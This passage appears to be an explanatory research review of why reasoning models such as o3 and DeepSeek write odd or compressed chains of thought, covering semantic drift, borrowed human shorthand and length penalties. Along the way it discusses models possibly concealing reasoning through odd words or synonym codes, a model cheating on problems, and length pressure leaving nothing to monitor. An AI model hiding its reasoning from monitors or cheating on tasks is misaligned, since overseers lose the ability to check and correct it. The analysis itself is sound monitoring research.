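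If models use odd words to conceal their reasoning, those words should be most common where a model has something to hide. But o3 used "marinade" more on science puzzles (8,344 times its rate in ordinary human text) than on puzzles about alignment (6,943 times), where people would be more likely to check its reasoning. A model could disguise its reasoning equally on every topic, but 1a3orn finds this implausible and sees no clear way for concealment to develop unless training penalizes what the chain of thought reveals. The word "watchers" would also do little to hide thoughts about being watched.

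A commenter on the typology suggested that a model could hide information in its choice among near-synonyms. If it had eight ways to describe a plan, such as "firm", "robust" and "sound", its choice could carry three bits. 1a3orn replied that those words already differ in meaning, so a model would have little reason to build a second code on top of them. Such a code would also look like ordinary prose, so it can't explain odd word choices like "marinade".

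If undirected drift is the explanation, a model's language changes for no particular reason, and keeping its reasoning in standard language should not lower its performance. DeepSeek's language reward slightly lowered coding scores, but any second objective might have done the same. Sullivan and Koller's Llama and Gemma runs seemed to drift in different directions, which fits this explanation, but Qwen didn't drift, which suggests that drift doesn't happen at a constant rate.

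The last possibility is that a model learns two habits that work well separately but interfere with each other. 1a3orn mentions the Stroop effect, in which people struggle to name the color of a word's ink when the word names a different color. If interference causes the odd text, it should appear mostly on unusual questions and should not increase greatly over training, because practice should resolve the conflicts. o3's odd words increased sharply during capability training and were common on ordinary science questions, so conflict is unlikely to be their main cause. Conflict might explain the loops better, since safety training could have added habits that clashed with the ones o3 already had.

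### Shorthand learned from people

*The unintelligibility is ours*, a later essay by 1a3orn, argues that most apparent shorthand in open models imitates human shorthand. It examines DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning about the order of events named after animals. Late in long chains of thought, the model dropped verbs such as "is", left out spaces after commas and occasionally used a Chinese phrase. These changes might look like the beginning of a more compact language, because DeepSeek penalized length in training.

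But the shorthand often saved no tokens. The model abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. "Cat" and "Ct" are one token each. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the full words. The model seems to have learned to imitate hurried handwritten notes, where "Dg" does save effort, rather than to save tokens.

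The essay's other clue is a spelling mistake in one chain of thought, which contained the nonsensical 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters sound the same, so someone typing Chinese by pronunciation could easily choose the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, and typing errors would serve no purpose in a new code designed for efficiency. This is good evidence that some of the mixed-language text in chains of thought comes from informal human writing, though a few examples can't show how much.

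A commenter on the essay pointed out that o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" looks nothing like human notes. People abbreviate and leave words out, but they rarely write the same irrelevant word twice in a row. The commenter's own explanation was slow drift. 1a3orn thought this unlikely but accepted that the essay had not argued against it.

A style can come from people and still be hard for others to read, since hurried notes often make sense only to their author. If RL amplified a model's habit of writing such notes, its reasoning would become harder to monitor even though the model learned the habit from people.

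### What length penalties add

Developers often penalize long reasoning because it costs money to run. Schoen expects such penalties to produce compressed prose, but he considers semantic drift, in which words take on new meanings, the harder problem for readers. In shorthand such as "linter complaining", both words keep their usual meanings. But a penalty on length can also lead a model to leave out steps it needs.

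*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) gives an example in which shortening the output reduced accuracy. The paper trained a small Llama model on arithmetic using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 for every token. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of grade school math word problems. The last column is an estimate of the average reward, calculated from the previous two columns.

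| RL step | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) | Estimated reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 78.4 | 53.9 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 48.2 | 41.6 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 29.4 | 35.6 | 0.209 |

The reward rose while accuracy fell, so the training optimized the formula as written. The formula penalized each token as much as a loss of half a percentage point of accuracy, and cutting 49 tokens raised the reward more than the additional wrong answers lowered it. With an average of only 29 tokens left, the model probably left out whole steps as well as unnecessary words.

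A more selective penalty can avoid much of this damage. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), penalizing the whole response shortened the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by more than 56% but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9%. Penalizing mainly the less important steps cut the average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens with no loss of accuracy.

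A limit on response length can have a similar effect to a penalty. Biddulph noticed that a model in an OpenAI experiment on cheating dropped words such as "the" and "is". He suggests that some responses ran out of space or time and earned no reward, which would have favored terse writing. The same model wrote long, useless attempts at problems that it was going to cheat on, so pressure to save words doesn't necessarily remove unnecessary reasoning.

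One commenter on Biddulph's post expected a strong length penalty to remove most vestigial reasoning. Length pressure also can't easily explain o3's loops, since every repeated word would lower the reward. Biddulph agreed with the commenter but warned that a penalty could encourage a model to pack hidden information into fewer tokens. In the loan task, it might lead the model to write no reasoning, leaving nothing to monitor.

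Shorter reasoning is not always less informative. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics with a length penalty, then tested whether the models' reasoning was faithful about hints placed in multiple-choice questions. Faithfulness increased, contrary to earlier work. They also found some laziness and shortcuts, but these did not greatly worry them.

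### Whether drift is the default

Schoen believes that RL for correct outcomes will at least change the meanings of some words unless something in training prevents it. 1a3orn and nostalgebraist regard o3 as an outlier, produced by its particular starting point or by faults in its training. The two sides disagree less than they sometimes appear to. Schoen accepts that developers can prevent drift, and 1a3orn and nostalgebraist don't claim that reasoning stays in tidy English by default. Nostalgebraist thinks that whether it does depends on the details of the training.

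The best evidence for Schoen's view is that unusual meanings became more common in successive checkpoints of o3. He also points to R1-Zero and Code World Model as signs that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. These models, along with *T1*, show that several developers had to deal with strange text during RL. But those developers reported mixed languages, repetition and gibberish, and none documented words changing meaning. Evidence for semantic drift in large reasoning models still comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

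The best evidence against o3's style being the default is that many models don't write like o3. 1a3orn read hundreds of chains of thought from Ling, MiniMax, DeepSeek and other open models without finding natural examples of unintelligible reasoning. According to nostalgebraist, some of the models with readable reasoning are more capable than o3 and probably had more RL. If o3's style were the default, some other developer who used a simple method and didn't worry about readability should have ended up with it.

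OpenAI's models also have verbal habits outside their reasoning. nostalgebraist noticed that a chat version of GPT-5.2 often announced how it would handle a tense conversation, with headings such as "I want to say this gently (but firmly)". Earlier models had not done this. Such habits suggest something in OpenAI's training makes models overuse stock phrases, which might also explain "marinade".

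However, reading many chains of thought reveals gibberish much more reliably than it reveals semantic drift. If another model gave a word a private meaning, as happened with "scoreboard", a casual reader could easily miss it. 1a3orn's refusal to count o3 and GPT-5 as separate cases is easier to defend.

The two sides also disagree about what readable reasoning shows. Schoen's suspicion that it results from training pressure is well founded for Claude. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained on the chain of thought in about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. But nostalgebraist objects that unseen pressure can explain any observation, and Schoen's treatment of R1 illustrates the problem. Schoen cited Jose's finding that R1 was illegible as support for his view, then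 attributed R1's readable reasoning to DeepSeek's countermeasures.

The same objection applies to explanations based on a good starting point or a training fault. Schoen complains that his opponents can propose a new fault whenever a model writes strangely, and that this approach would not have predicted the non-Latin text in GPT-5.3-Codex. nostalgebraist replied that new oddities in an OpenAI model were to be expected, but admitted making this argument only after the fact. As long as developers keep their training methods secret, neither side can learn much from finished models.

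Runs with known rewards are more informative. If Schoen is right, models trained only for correct answers should usually drift, whatever their starting point, whereas nostalgebraist's explanation implies that the result should vary a great deal between starting models. Sullivan and Koller's results on small models fit nostalgebraist's explanation somewhat better, since Llama and Gemma seemed to drift and Qwen didn't. However, the study measured legibility rather than changes in meaning.

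R1-Zero would be a better test because its weights and those of its base model are public. Researchers could give both models the same prompts, look for words that R1-Zero uses in unusual senses, and check how often the base model uses them the same way.
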